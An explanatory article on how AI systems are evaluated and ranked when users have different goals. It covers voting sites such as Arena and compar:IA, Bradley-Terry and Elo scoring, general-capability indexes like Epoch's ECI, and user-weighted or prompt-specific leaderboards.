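# Standard evaluations of AI systems when users want different things

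## How AI systems are scored, and where the user's goal enters

Evaluating AI systems means testing them under set conditions so that people can compare them. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that answer requests in ordinary language and carry out longer jobs such as writing software. Arena (2026), a public voting site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranked 427 of them in November 2026, more than anyone has time to try. Buyers, programmers and other interested people therefore rely on published results from benchmarks and leaderboards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A leaderboard is a published ranking of systems, based on benchmark scores or people's votes.

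Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, writes in its *Leaderboards documentation* that people commonly use leaderboards "to find the best model for a specific use case". But a system's headline rank is usually the same for everyone, whether they want help with tax law or a bedtime story.

### Tests with an answer key

The simplest kind of benchmark works like an exam. Its designers write questions with fixed answers, give them to each system and report the share it gets right. For programming tasks, automatic tests replace the answer key, and the code either passes or fails. When a task has no single right answer, such as writing a business memo, the designers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a grader (a person or another language model) checks the answer against it.

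*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the voting site, attributes the popularity of fixed questions with known answers partly to their low cost and reproducibility. It also lists the limitations of such tests: they miss the open-endedness of real conversation, their questions leak into training data over time, and for many complex tasks nobody can settle what the right answer is.

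Publishers often combine several benchmark scores into one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for 25%.

### One vote on compar:IA

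Voting sites collect pairwise comparisons instead of using an answer key. A person sees two answers to the same prompt (the request typed into the system) and picks the better one. Chiang and colleagues chose this design because they found it hard to set one consistent grading rubric for a large crowd of users, so they let each voter decide what counts as better.

The French government runs a site of this kind, compar:IA, through its Ministry of Culture and its interministerial digital directorate. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe what happens on a visit:

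1. The user ticks a box to allow reuse of the data, opens no account, and types a request on any subject.
2. Two systems answer. The site shows the answers side by side, without names, and the user can carry on the conversation for as long as she likes.
3. She reacts to individual messages, or votes on the whole conversation by choosing the response she prefers. compar:IA also invites her to judge by set criteria, such as how relevant or useful the answers were.
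4. The site then reveals which systems she was talking to, with a description of each and an estimate of the energy they used.

The names stay hidden until the end so that a famous brand does not sway the vote. Arena follows the same rule and, according to its *FAQ*, excludes votes cast after the reveal from its official rankings. Between October 2024 and February 2026, compar:IA gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the material is in French.

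### From votes to a score

*From votes to a leaderboard* (2026) explains why compar:IA doesn't turn votes into a ranking by counting wins. A system that has won three duels out of three would have a perfect win rate on almost no evidence, and a win over a weak opponent would count as much as a win over a strong one.

compar:IA and Arena both use a Bradley-Terry model instead, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each system one strength score and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores. If system A has score s_A and system B has score s_B, then

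P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where e is the constant 2.718… Equal scores give each system a probability of one half. As A pulls ahead, its probability climbs towards one without reaching it. To find the scores, a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only differences matter, so the operator can add any constant to every score without changing a single prediction.

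Leaderboards tend to write these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale a 400-point gap means odds of about ten to one, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, explain. With ratings R_A and R_B the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

For a gap of 100 points, dividing by 400 gives 0.25, ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64. The stronger system therefore wins about 64% of votes and loses more than a third. The model also predicts results for pairs of systems that have never been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should win about 76% of votes against C.

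In June 2026, compar:IA's first-placed system scored 1,153 and its 43rd scored 1,053. If the site follows the 400-point convention, the leader would lose roughly one vote in three to the 43rd. On Arena's general text ranking of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth with 1,502. That 25-point gap means an expected split of votes of about 54 to 46.

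### The missing voter

The formula has a term for each system but none for the person voting. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the model's main conceptual flaw, because the model treats every comparison as if it came from one average person. The model also requires unbiased sampling of the comparisons and a network of match-ups that links every system, directly or indirectly, to every other (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). An operator can work towards both of these conditions by pairing systems carefully, but no pairing scheme will make the voters alike.

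Suppose two people ask an AI system, "What is 15% off £240?" One is in a shop and wants only "£204". The other is a pupil revising for a test, who wants to be shown the method and work out the last step herself. If they compare a bare number with a worked hint, the shopper votes for the number and the pupil votes for the hint. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their two votes rates the answers as equally good, although each of them thinks one is better.

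The same thing can happen in a large crowd. Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes. Every user might choose A about 64% of the time, or 64% of users might always choose A while the other 36% always choose B. The scores are 100 points apart in both cases, but in the second, A is the wrong recommendation for the 36% who prefer B. To tell the cases apart, an analyst needs repeated votes that can be linked to the same person, or some information about who the voters are. Arena's public data omit the voter's identity, as Moondra and colleagues note, and compar:IA does not collect age, profession or education.

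Real votes on mathematics questions show a mixture of this sort. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at Arena comparisons in which both answers were correct and the voter still picked a winner. They had a language model tag the style of each answer. Of the winning answers, 50% were tagged for conciseness and 48% for elaboration. These figures suggest that no single style would have pleased everybody, though they don't prove that people disagree, because the questions differed as well as the voters.

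### Where a goal gets in

Someone's goal shapes every score, even if nobody wrote it down, starting with the choice of tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in August, it said it aimed to keep the index "the most useful synthesis metric for developers". The suite is mainly in English and text-based. That is sensible for developers, but a novelist or a Portuguese-speaking nurse has less reason to care about the result.

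On a voting site the users bring the tasks, and the mix they bring has the same effect. Jung and colleagues found that programming and software made up about 30% of prompts in an Arena dataset from 2025. Arena's own figures for November 2026 are similar: of 9.2 million text votes, 3.1 million fall under software and IT services. When Arena ranks systems on those votes alone, Gemini 4 Carbon stays first but Claude Fable 5.2 drops from eighth place to somewhere below fifteenth. (The scores are bunched so tightly that a fall of several places may cost a system only a few votes in a hundred.)

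The scoring rule also favours some users over others, though less visibly. According to a breakdown of version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index by Sebastian Raschka, a writer on machine learning, accuracy on a test of factual recall contributes 10% of the total score and the "non-hallucination rate" on that test another 5%. The second figure rewards a system for admitting that it doesn't know instead of inventing an answer. A user who checks every answer may prefer a system that always guesses, while one who can't check would much rather be told "I don't know". The two-to-one weighting is a compromise between these users, and other weightings would be just as defensible. Even a simple answer key can favour one user over another, since a key that looks for "£204" gives full marks to the shopper's answer and none to the hint the pupil wanted.

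The overall score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose system A scores 80 on coding and 50 on office work, while B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 62.5. If office work counts for 70%, B leads by 63.5 to 59 with the same test results. Artificial Analysis openly varies the weights in a set of indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets them by how often each capability appears in the real work of a field, so in finance and accounting, for example, multi-step office tasks count for 30% and business knowledge for 25%.

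A rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, shows how much such choices matter. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse, with values around 0 meaning no relation. With five systems, swapping two neighbours lowers the usual version (Spearman's) from 1 to 0.9, and swapping first with third lowers it to 0.6. Jung and colleagues ranked the systems in their Arena data separately for each kind of prompt and compared each ranking with the overall one. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. The overall ranking is therefore a safe guide for someone with a home maintenance question, but someone analysing data would do better to check the ranking for that kind of task.

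The results of a voting site depend as much on who votes as on anything the operator decides. compar:IA's voters are volunteers, many of whom the project reached through schools and other institutions, and Termignon and colleagues say they lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. Because the site may publish any conversation, users hold back confidential work, so few conversations cover law, healthcare or company decisions. The site records nothing about who the voters are, so the team cannot reweight the votes to match the French public. On the ranking page, the team describes the result as the subjective preferences of the site's users, not a measure of factual accuracy.

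### Two problems

The shopper and the pupil both know what they want, but combining their wishes into one verdict would be difficult even if both described those wishes perfectly. Economists and political theorists call this problem social choice and have long studied it, mostly with elections in mind.

Finding out what any one person wants is a separate problem, which exists even without a leaderboard. Elicitation means any procedure for trying to find this out, such as a survey, an interview, a vote or a clarifying question. Different procedures elicit different kinds of preference. A stated preference is what a person says they want, usually in general terms, such as "I like thorough explanations". A revealed preference is what their choices or ratings of actual answers imply they want. Suppose the pupil tells a survey that she wants to see the method, then votes for the short answer nine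 times out of ten. Her votes may show her real taste or only that she was in a hurry, and her statement may be a considered goal or just what a good pupil is supposed to say. Leaderboards built from votes use revealed preferences, typically with no argument for that choice.

The two problems need different remedies. A fairer rule for adding up votes doesn't help if the votes don't record what people want. Even a perfect interview with every user wouldn't settle whose wishes should determine the ranking.

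Researchers take four broad positions on how to evaluate AI systems when users want different things. Some hold that one general scale is enough, citing the finding that a single underlying score fits most benchmark data. Jung and colleagues would fit evaluation to each user's purpose by letting readers choose and weight the kinds of prompt that matter to them. Haghtalab and colleagues would keep one public ranking but build it to represent every large group, using a condition called local stability, under which no more than one in k users may prefer the same lower-ranked system to all of the top k. The most sceptical researchers argue that many recorded preferences are too unsettled to support any ranking, because people construct them while answering the question.

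## The case for one general scale

A user who wants help with contracts and a user who wants help with calculus can rely on the same ranking if the systems that are better at contracts are also better at calculus. Supporters of a single general scale think this is usually true. They can accept that users want different things, because they claim only that these differences seldom change which system a user should choose.

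### Forty-one benchmarks, one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a general scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It compares the index to an IQ test, in that the index is meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Most systems have taken only some of these tests, so a plain average would overrate systems that took the easy ones. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every system together.

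The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

expected score of system m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the system's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent and a slope added. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

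Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A system with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML, 4.6 × 0.08 is 0.368, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)) is 0.59. On ARC-AGI, 4.6 × 0.21 is 0.966, which gives 0.72. So a score of 59% on one test and 72% on the other are evidence of the same capability. Epoch's expected scores at three levels are:

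| System's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Curves like these let Epoch compare systems that have no test in common. If one system scored 59% on WeirdML and another scored 48% on ARC-AGI, the first belongs near 150 and the second near 145. In practice, Epoch leaves out any system with fewer than four scores in the informative middle range. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from 2024, sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, sits at 150.

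The formula gives each system a single number, which may not be enough to match the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledged at the start that capability is not really a single number, but they wanted to see how far the simplest version would go. They had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and compared each score with the one the formula predicts. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. That is a good fit for a single number per system, though it looks slightly better than it is because they had used the same scores to fit the formula.

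### How closely the tests agree

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs to see how similarly they rank systems. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is the best evidence for a general scale. On these figures, a maths test is only a slightly better guide than a coding test for someone who cares only about maths, even though they would expect it to be far better.

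Principal component analysis looks for the same kind of pattern across all the benchmarks at once. A chart of a school class might show each pupil's maths mark along the bottom and physics mark up the side. If pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the other, the dots form a long thin cloud that slopes upwards. A pupil's position along the cloud's length, the first principal component, shows how good she is at the two subjects overall, and her position across its width, the second component, shows whether she leans towards maths or physics. With 40 tests nobody can draw the chart, but a computer can still find the direction in which the dots are most spread out, then the next most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each component is a weighted sum of the test scores and accounts for a share of the variance, the total spread of the dots.

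Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the twelve most heavily weighted benchmarks, so a system scores high on it by doing well across the benchmarks. The first component of a set of human cognitive tests typically accounts for a similar share, 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

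To see whether the remaining components meant anything, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the second was larger than chance would produce, and only slightly. It gave positive weights to tests of long tasks done on a computer, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard maths. Greg Burnham, who ran the analysis, was puzzled by this mixture until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five systems that scored highest on the component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

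On this evidence, a benchmark score mostly reflects general capability, plus noise and a small, uncertain effect of which company built the system. However, Epoch estimated missing scores from those of similar systems, which may have made the data look tidier than they are.

### A precedent from search engines

Most of these benchmarks have right answers, so they can't show what happens when users disagree about the answers. Researchers who test search engines have dealt with that problem since the 1960s. Usually, a human assessor reads a set of documents and marks which ones are relevant to a question, and a search system scores well if it ranks those documents near the top. Critics objected that another assessor would have marked different documents, which might have changed which system scored best.

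In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees tested this objection at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the long-standing TREC search trials. For each of 48 questions, she collected judgments from the assessor who had written it and two other people. According to NIST, there were 14 assessors in total.

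Assessors disagreed a great deal about which documents were relevant. When Voorhees compared the question's author with each of two other assessors, both people in the pair agreed on 42% and 49% of the documents that at least one of them had called relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalyses her data, concludes that even these figures are too high, because her sample contained a large share of the documents that the question's author had marked as relevant. Its estimates for the full set of documents are 30% and 35%.

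Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems repeatedly, each time with a different answer key made by mixing the three sets of judgments. She compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of system pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. The mean was 0.938, which means that changing the answer key reversed about 16 of the 528 pairs on average. NIST reports similar results with other questions, other measures and other kinds of assessor.

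In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees stresses that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor while the comparison between systems holds. A strict assessor marks every system down. Odd judgments also tend to average out, since one that helps a system on one question may help its rival on the next.

Older experiments had similar results. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, found seven that measured how disagreement affects rankings. In one from 1968, two sets of judgments agreed only 30% of the time but produced the same ranking of three search techniques. In another, from 1970, rankings of 19 indexing methods based on three experts' judgments had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the ranking based on the original users' judgments.

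If users of AI systems resemble these assessors, two users could disagree about half the answers they read and still agree about which system is better. HUMAINE, a large study of people's preferences between AI systems, did find a clear overall winner.

The resemblance is imperfect because Voorhees's assessors judged for the same purpose, working from a written description of what the searcher wanted, while the shopper and the pupil typed the same words for different purposes. Harter, quoted by Saracevic, dismissed most of the experiments before Voorhees's for a related reason, that they had little to do with real users. Saracevic thinks that goes too far but agrees that seven experiments are few.

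In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with queries that had no description attached. Eight researchers rejudged results for 43 short queries, with two researchers assigned to each query, and wrote down what they thought each query meant. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty speaking), one researcher imagined a patient's sibling who was worried about the future, while the other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types. Their judgments agreed barely more often than random ones would have.

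Even so, the overall ranking of systems changed little. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the new ones averaged 0.88. Spearman's correlation, which Epoch uses, was 0.97 for the same rankings, much closer agreement than Epoch found between benchmarks. This is strong support for the general-scale view, because here the assessors had actually imagined different users.

But the top of the ranking was less stable than the rest. Old keyword-based systems kept their places, while systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. Parry and colleagues also used the original answer key to score the new assessors as if they were search systems. The assessors' combined judgments scored 0.81 out of 1, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. At that level, a higher score may mean only that a system agrees more closely with the person who wrote the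 key.

### Old systems and new ones

A similar problem affects the correlations between AI benchmarks. A system from 2025 beats a system from 2019 at nearly everything, so test scores will correlate strongly in any collection of systems that contains both.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose five systems from 2021 and five from 2025 take the same two tests. Every newer system beats every older one on both tests, but among systems of the same age, scores on the two tests are unrelated. The rank correlation across all ten will still average about 0.76, even though a buyer choosing among the five newer systems couldn't use scores on one test to predict scores on the other.

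Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 is slightly lower than that, so age alone could explain correlations of this size, though it may not. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, and that some pairs of benchmarks share only a handful of systems. One of its benchmarks covers systems from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Another covers only systems released since December 2024, which Epoch thinks makes it more likely to disagree with other tests.

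As a check, Krakauer compared systems of about the same age on four older benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight systems from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 and the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. Among seven systems from the following six months, the figures were 0.73 and 80%. Among four systems released from September 2024 onwards, they were 0.43 and 64%.

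This looks like a general factor weakening, but four systems are far too few to establish it. With only four, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and one unusual system can change the result. Krakauer calls the results provisional. Some of the fall may also be due to high scores. By late 2024 the best systems were close to full marks on some of these tests, and when all the systems score about 90%, their order depends largely on luck. The figures do show that strong agreement in one generation of systems does not guarantee strong agreement in the next.

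### Choosing between the leaders

Few people need an index to know that a new system is better than one from 2019. They want to choose between this year's leading systems, and a general score is less useful for that. When Ho and colleagues ranked systems in late 2025, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale they used. The best systems had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth was equivalent to less than five months of progress.

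With gaps that small, a system's particular strengths can easily matter more than its general score. Ho and colleagues found examples where their formula failed. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They suggested building a version of the scale with several dimensions.

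Epoch AI has since introduced separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. For the first two, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each system's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A system with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at maths as a typical system with a general ECI of 160. If a rival scores 157 on both, it ranks higher on the general index, but a mathematician should choose the first system.

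The differences among real systems are often smaller than this. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher on software engineering than on the general index (ECI), and lower on maths. In the two latest models it covers, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the maths score was within one point of the general score. One point near the middle of the ECI's range corresponds to about five percentage points on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI and about two on a shallow one like WeirdML. A user could reasonably ignore a difference of that size, particularly if the systems also differ in price. Epoch's site also lets readers design their own version of the index, a small step towards the user-weighted leaderboards that other researchers propose.

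The general index contains almost nothing on cybersecurity, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build its cybersecurity index. A security specialist who relied on the general score was therefore relying on tests of other kinds of work. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The first component of such a collection is general only across the tests its builders chose. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised system may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

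The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't measure users' preferences. Its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out leaderboards that report Elo-style ratings, such as WebDev Arena, where people vote on websites that AI systems have built. The index credits a system for getting a sum right, but doesn't account for whether the user wanted just the answer or an explanation of how to reach it. Jung and colleagues studied Arena votes between two correct answers, and those votes depended on something the ECI doesn't measure. Systems with higher general scores might also be better at judging what each user wants, but benchmarks with fixed answers can't confirm this.

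### Deep or contingent

How much to trust a general score for an unusual job depends on why scores on different evaluations move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent".

In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. A company that raises this ability improves its system at everything, including tasks nobody there has thought about. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and progress on one does nothing for the others. Scores rise together there only because customers want systems that can do many things and companies pay for work on all of them.

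AI has produced both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text, outperformed specialised programs at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look about the same in either world, so the size of the first component can't show which one we are in. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. The maths gap has narrowed more recently, but the reason is unclear. Anthropic may have put more work into maths, as the contingent account would suggest, or general progress may have improved maths too.

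Epoch sees somewhat stronger evidence in companies' heavy spending on industry-specific training material, which would make little sense if general ability were enough for every industry. Even this is inconclusive, since training on one industry's tasks might improve performance on others.

A direct test would be to give the systems a task unlike anything in their training and see whether the results follow the general score. Outsiders can't easily identify such a task because they don't know what the training data contain. The benchmarks that attract attention also tend to be ones the best systems do badly on, so they are a skewed sample of possible tasks.

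Suppose a parish archivist wants help reading eighteenth-century handwriting in a regional dialect, and no benchmark in the index covers her work. In the deep world, the system with the highest general score is still her best choice, and next year's leader will probably be better at reading her documents even if no company has heard of them. In the contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", and few companies will pay for improvement on her documents. The top-ranked system might read them no better than the tenth, and she would have to try several on her own pages to find out.

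## The case for evaluating against each user's purpose

An archivist who tries several AI systems on her own pages is running a small evaluation. Some researchers recommend this kind of evaluation to everyone. They think a result is meaningful only for a stated user with a stated goal. Two people with different goals can follow the same procedure and correctly reach different verdicts.

The idea is older than chatbots. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard better known as ISO 9241-11, was first published in 1998. It defines usability as how far "specified users" can achieve "specified goals" with a product effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction "in a specified context of use". Efficiency includes the time, effort and money users spend.

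A note in the standard adds that usability "is not an attribute of a product". A railway ticket machine may suit a commuter who buys the same ticket every morning and baffle a tourist. Under ISO's definition, the machine has no usability independent of its users and their goals. ISO still expects purchasers and consumer organisations to use the definition when they compare products, but they first have to say who the users are and what they are trying to do. The standard leaves the choice of test to the people making the comparison.

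If the same holds for AI, "the best system" is an incomplete phrase, like "the nearest station".

### What a leaderboard leaves out

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes a similar argument about leaderboards using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. It compares the utility a leaderboard would get from a system, if it were a consumer, with the utility a practitioner would get from putting that system to work. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky admit that this treatment of leaderboards is unorthodox, but it let them list the specific ways the two utilities differ.

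Only rank counts on a leaderboard, so a system that improves from 86% to 88% accuracy without overtaking a rival stays in the same position, although a practitioner now gets fewer wrong answers. Most rankings also leave out how much a system costs to run, how much energy it uses, how long it takes to respond, and how well it handles inputs unlike those in the test. Some sites have since begun to publish part of this information, though compar:IA's energy estimates, for example, don't affect its scores.

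Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also thought leaderboards affected which systems developers built. They imagined a task on which two simple programs reach 78% and 81% accuracy and a large model leads with 92%. A lightweight, cheap system with 85% would suit many practitioners, but it would never top the ranking, so few developers would build one.

Proponents of evaluating against each user's purpose argue that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They think leaderboards should instead publish the figures practitioners care about and let each reader decide how to weight them.

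Suppose a leaderboard scores each system from 0 to 100 on accuracy, brevity and cheapness, where higher is better. A tax adviser gives accuracy 80% of the weight, and brevity and cheapness 10% each. A shopkeeper who wants a screen by the till to answer thousands of simple questions a day gives accuracy 20%, and brevity and cheapness 40% each.

| System | Accuracy | Brevity | Cheapness | Adviser's score | Shopkeeper's score |
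|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 79 | 46 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 76 | 64 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 90 | 74 | 86 |

The adviser's score for system A is 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 79. Her ranking is A, B, C and the shopkeeper's is C, B, A, a rank correlation of −1. They used the same measurements and neither of them made a mistake. A leaderboard that weighted the three figures equally would put C first, which is the adviser's worst option. (A user who splits the remaining weight equally between brevity and cheapness should choose A over C only if accuracy gets more than about 73% of the total.)

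The rankings can reverse only because each system has a strength the others lack. If system D scored 95 on all three measures, both users would put it first. Scores on different capabilities tend to rise together, as supporters of a general scale can fairly point out, but brevity and price aren't capabilities, and there is no reason to expect them to follow the same pattern.

### A ranking for each prompt

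Reweighting is easy when a leaderboard publishes separate figures, but a voting site has only votes, and most of them are about something other than the reader's own work. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern SQL, and a stable ranking for SQL alone needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total, which would take months.

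They trained a language model to predict the ranking instead:

1. They take a small language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, and remove its last layer, which normally predicts the next word.
2. In its place they put a layer that outputs one strength score for each of 130 AI systems.
3. They train the model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For each vote, the model reads the prompt and produces its scores. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of the two competing systems into a predicted result, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual vote more probable.
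4. A user can then enter a new prompt and get a ranking for it, without waiting for any of the 130 systems to answer.

The formula is the usual one, except that the scores depend on the prompt. If they were the same for every prompt, the result would be an ordinary overall leaderboard.

A company may want one ranking for all the prompts its staff typed last month. The method predicts the result of every match-up on every prompt, averages the predictions and fits a single set of scores to the averages. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of beating system B on one prompt and a 50% chance on another. The average is 70%, so the combined scores should also give A a 70% chance. Averaging A's score lead over B on the two prompts would give 75%, which is too high.

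Frick and colleagues tested the model on 41,507 votes that were not in its training data. It predicted them much better than the overall ranking did, and this improvement was several times the overall ranking's advantage over a coin toss.

In January 2025 they also tried it on Arena as a router, a program that passes each prompt to whichever of 34 systems the model ranks first for it. The best version scored 1,389, and the best single system it could choose, Google's Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1,364. That 25-point lead corresponds to about 54% of votes. When they compared the router and the single systems on their weakest categories, the lead grew to 51 points, or about 57% of votes.

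Someone who had sent every prompt to Gemini-exp-1206 would have lost fairly little on average, as a supporter of one general scale would expect. People whose work fell into a category where that system was weak would have lost more.

The router's advantage might also have been greater if the model had used more information about the users. Its only input is the prompt, so the shopper and the pupil get the same ranking when they both type "What is 15% off £240?" A longer history of each user's prompts might distinguish them, since the pupil probably asks about fractions too. Researchers can't check this with Arena's public data, which omit the voter's identity.

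### Rankings that readers build

Jung and colleagues let readers choose the prompts themselves. They sorted 135,634 Arena votes into 400 narrow topics, then grouped these into 53 categories under eight headings. In their interface, a reader selects the topics that apply to her and can give some of them double weight. The interface ranks the systems by their win rate on the selected topics and updates the ranking as she changes her choices. She can also open a topic to read real prompts, in case its name is misleading.

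A user's choices can greatly change a system's rank. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 of its 168 decided votes. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

Jung and colleagues held 45-minute sessions with ten people, among them AI engineers, a credit analyst and a university lecturer. After a short tutorial, each used the interface to choose one of ten systems for a particular job. One participant was choosing a system for maths teaching, and kept the high-school and early undergraduate topics but dropped the advanced ones. Another, who had thought Claude Opus was the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics that mattered for the job. The participants liked being able to see why a system ranked where it did. But nobody checked whether they made better choices than they would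 have with the ordinary leaderboard.

Choosing the prompts also doesn't improve the votes. Jung and colleagues found that when one system answered a maths question correctly and the other didn't, voters picked the correct answer only 74% of the time. A teacher who builds a maths ranking from such votes is relying partly on people who picked the wrong answer. More than 1,000 of the prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters named a winner for 79% of them even though the replies were often nearly identical. Jung and colleagues suggest letting readers choose the measure as well as the topic, so that the teacher could rank systems by correct answers.

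### Criteria in the user's own words

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, let users say what counts as a good answer. They focused on everyday and creative requests, where taste matters most. Two annotators checked 50 pairs of answers to such requests and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

On their leaderboard, a user chooses topics from a bank of 522 real prompts and writes a criterion, such as "Preference for concise responses that are easy to read". A small language model, called a customisable reward model, then takes the criterion, a prompt and two answers, and selects the answer that fits the criterion better. One of the two answers always comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each system's rank depends on how often its answers are chosen over Gemini's.

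They built the training data from 10,794 Arena votes. For each vote, they gave the two answers to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it why someone might prefer the first and why someone might prefer the second. Each vote therefore became two examples, one with a criterion that favored the first answer and one with a criterion that favored the second, so the reward model couldn't succeed by learning which answers people usually like.

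Jia and colleagues then ranked 12 systems under four criteria. DeepSeek-R1 came first for detailed analysis and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last, but they swapped places when the criterion was concision. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.83, so roughly nine in ten pairs of systems changed order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a good all-round choice for anyone who didn't mind length. It ranked first for a creative tone, second for step-by-step structure and third for detail, but eighth for concision.

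The two length criteria are near opposites, so a tool that follows its instructions should produce near-opposite rankings. The −0.83 is good evidence that this one does. It doesn't show how many users hold such opposed views, because the researchers wrote the criteria for this test. Real users may also find it hard to write down what they want before they see any answers.

### Tests built around one request

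A tester can also start from a single request and work out what would satisfy it. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 77 tasks of the kind people give AI agents, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. These tasks can have many right answers. For example, many different bags could satisfy a user who asks for one under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking.

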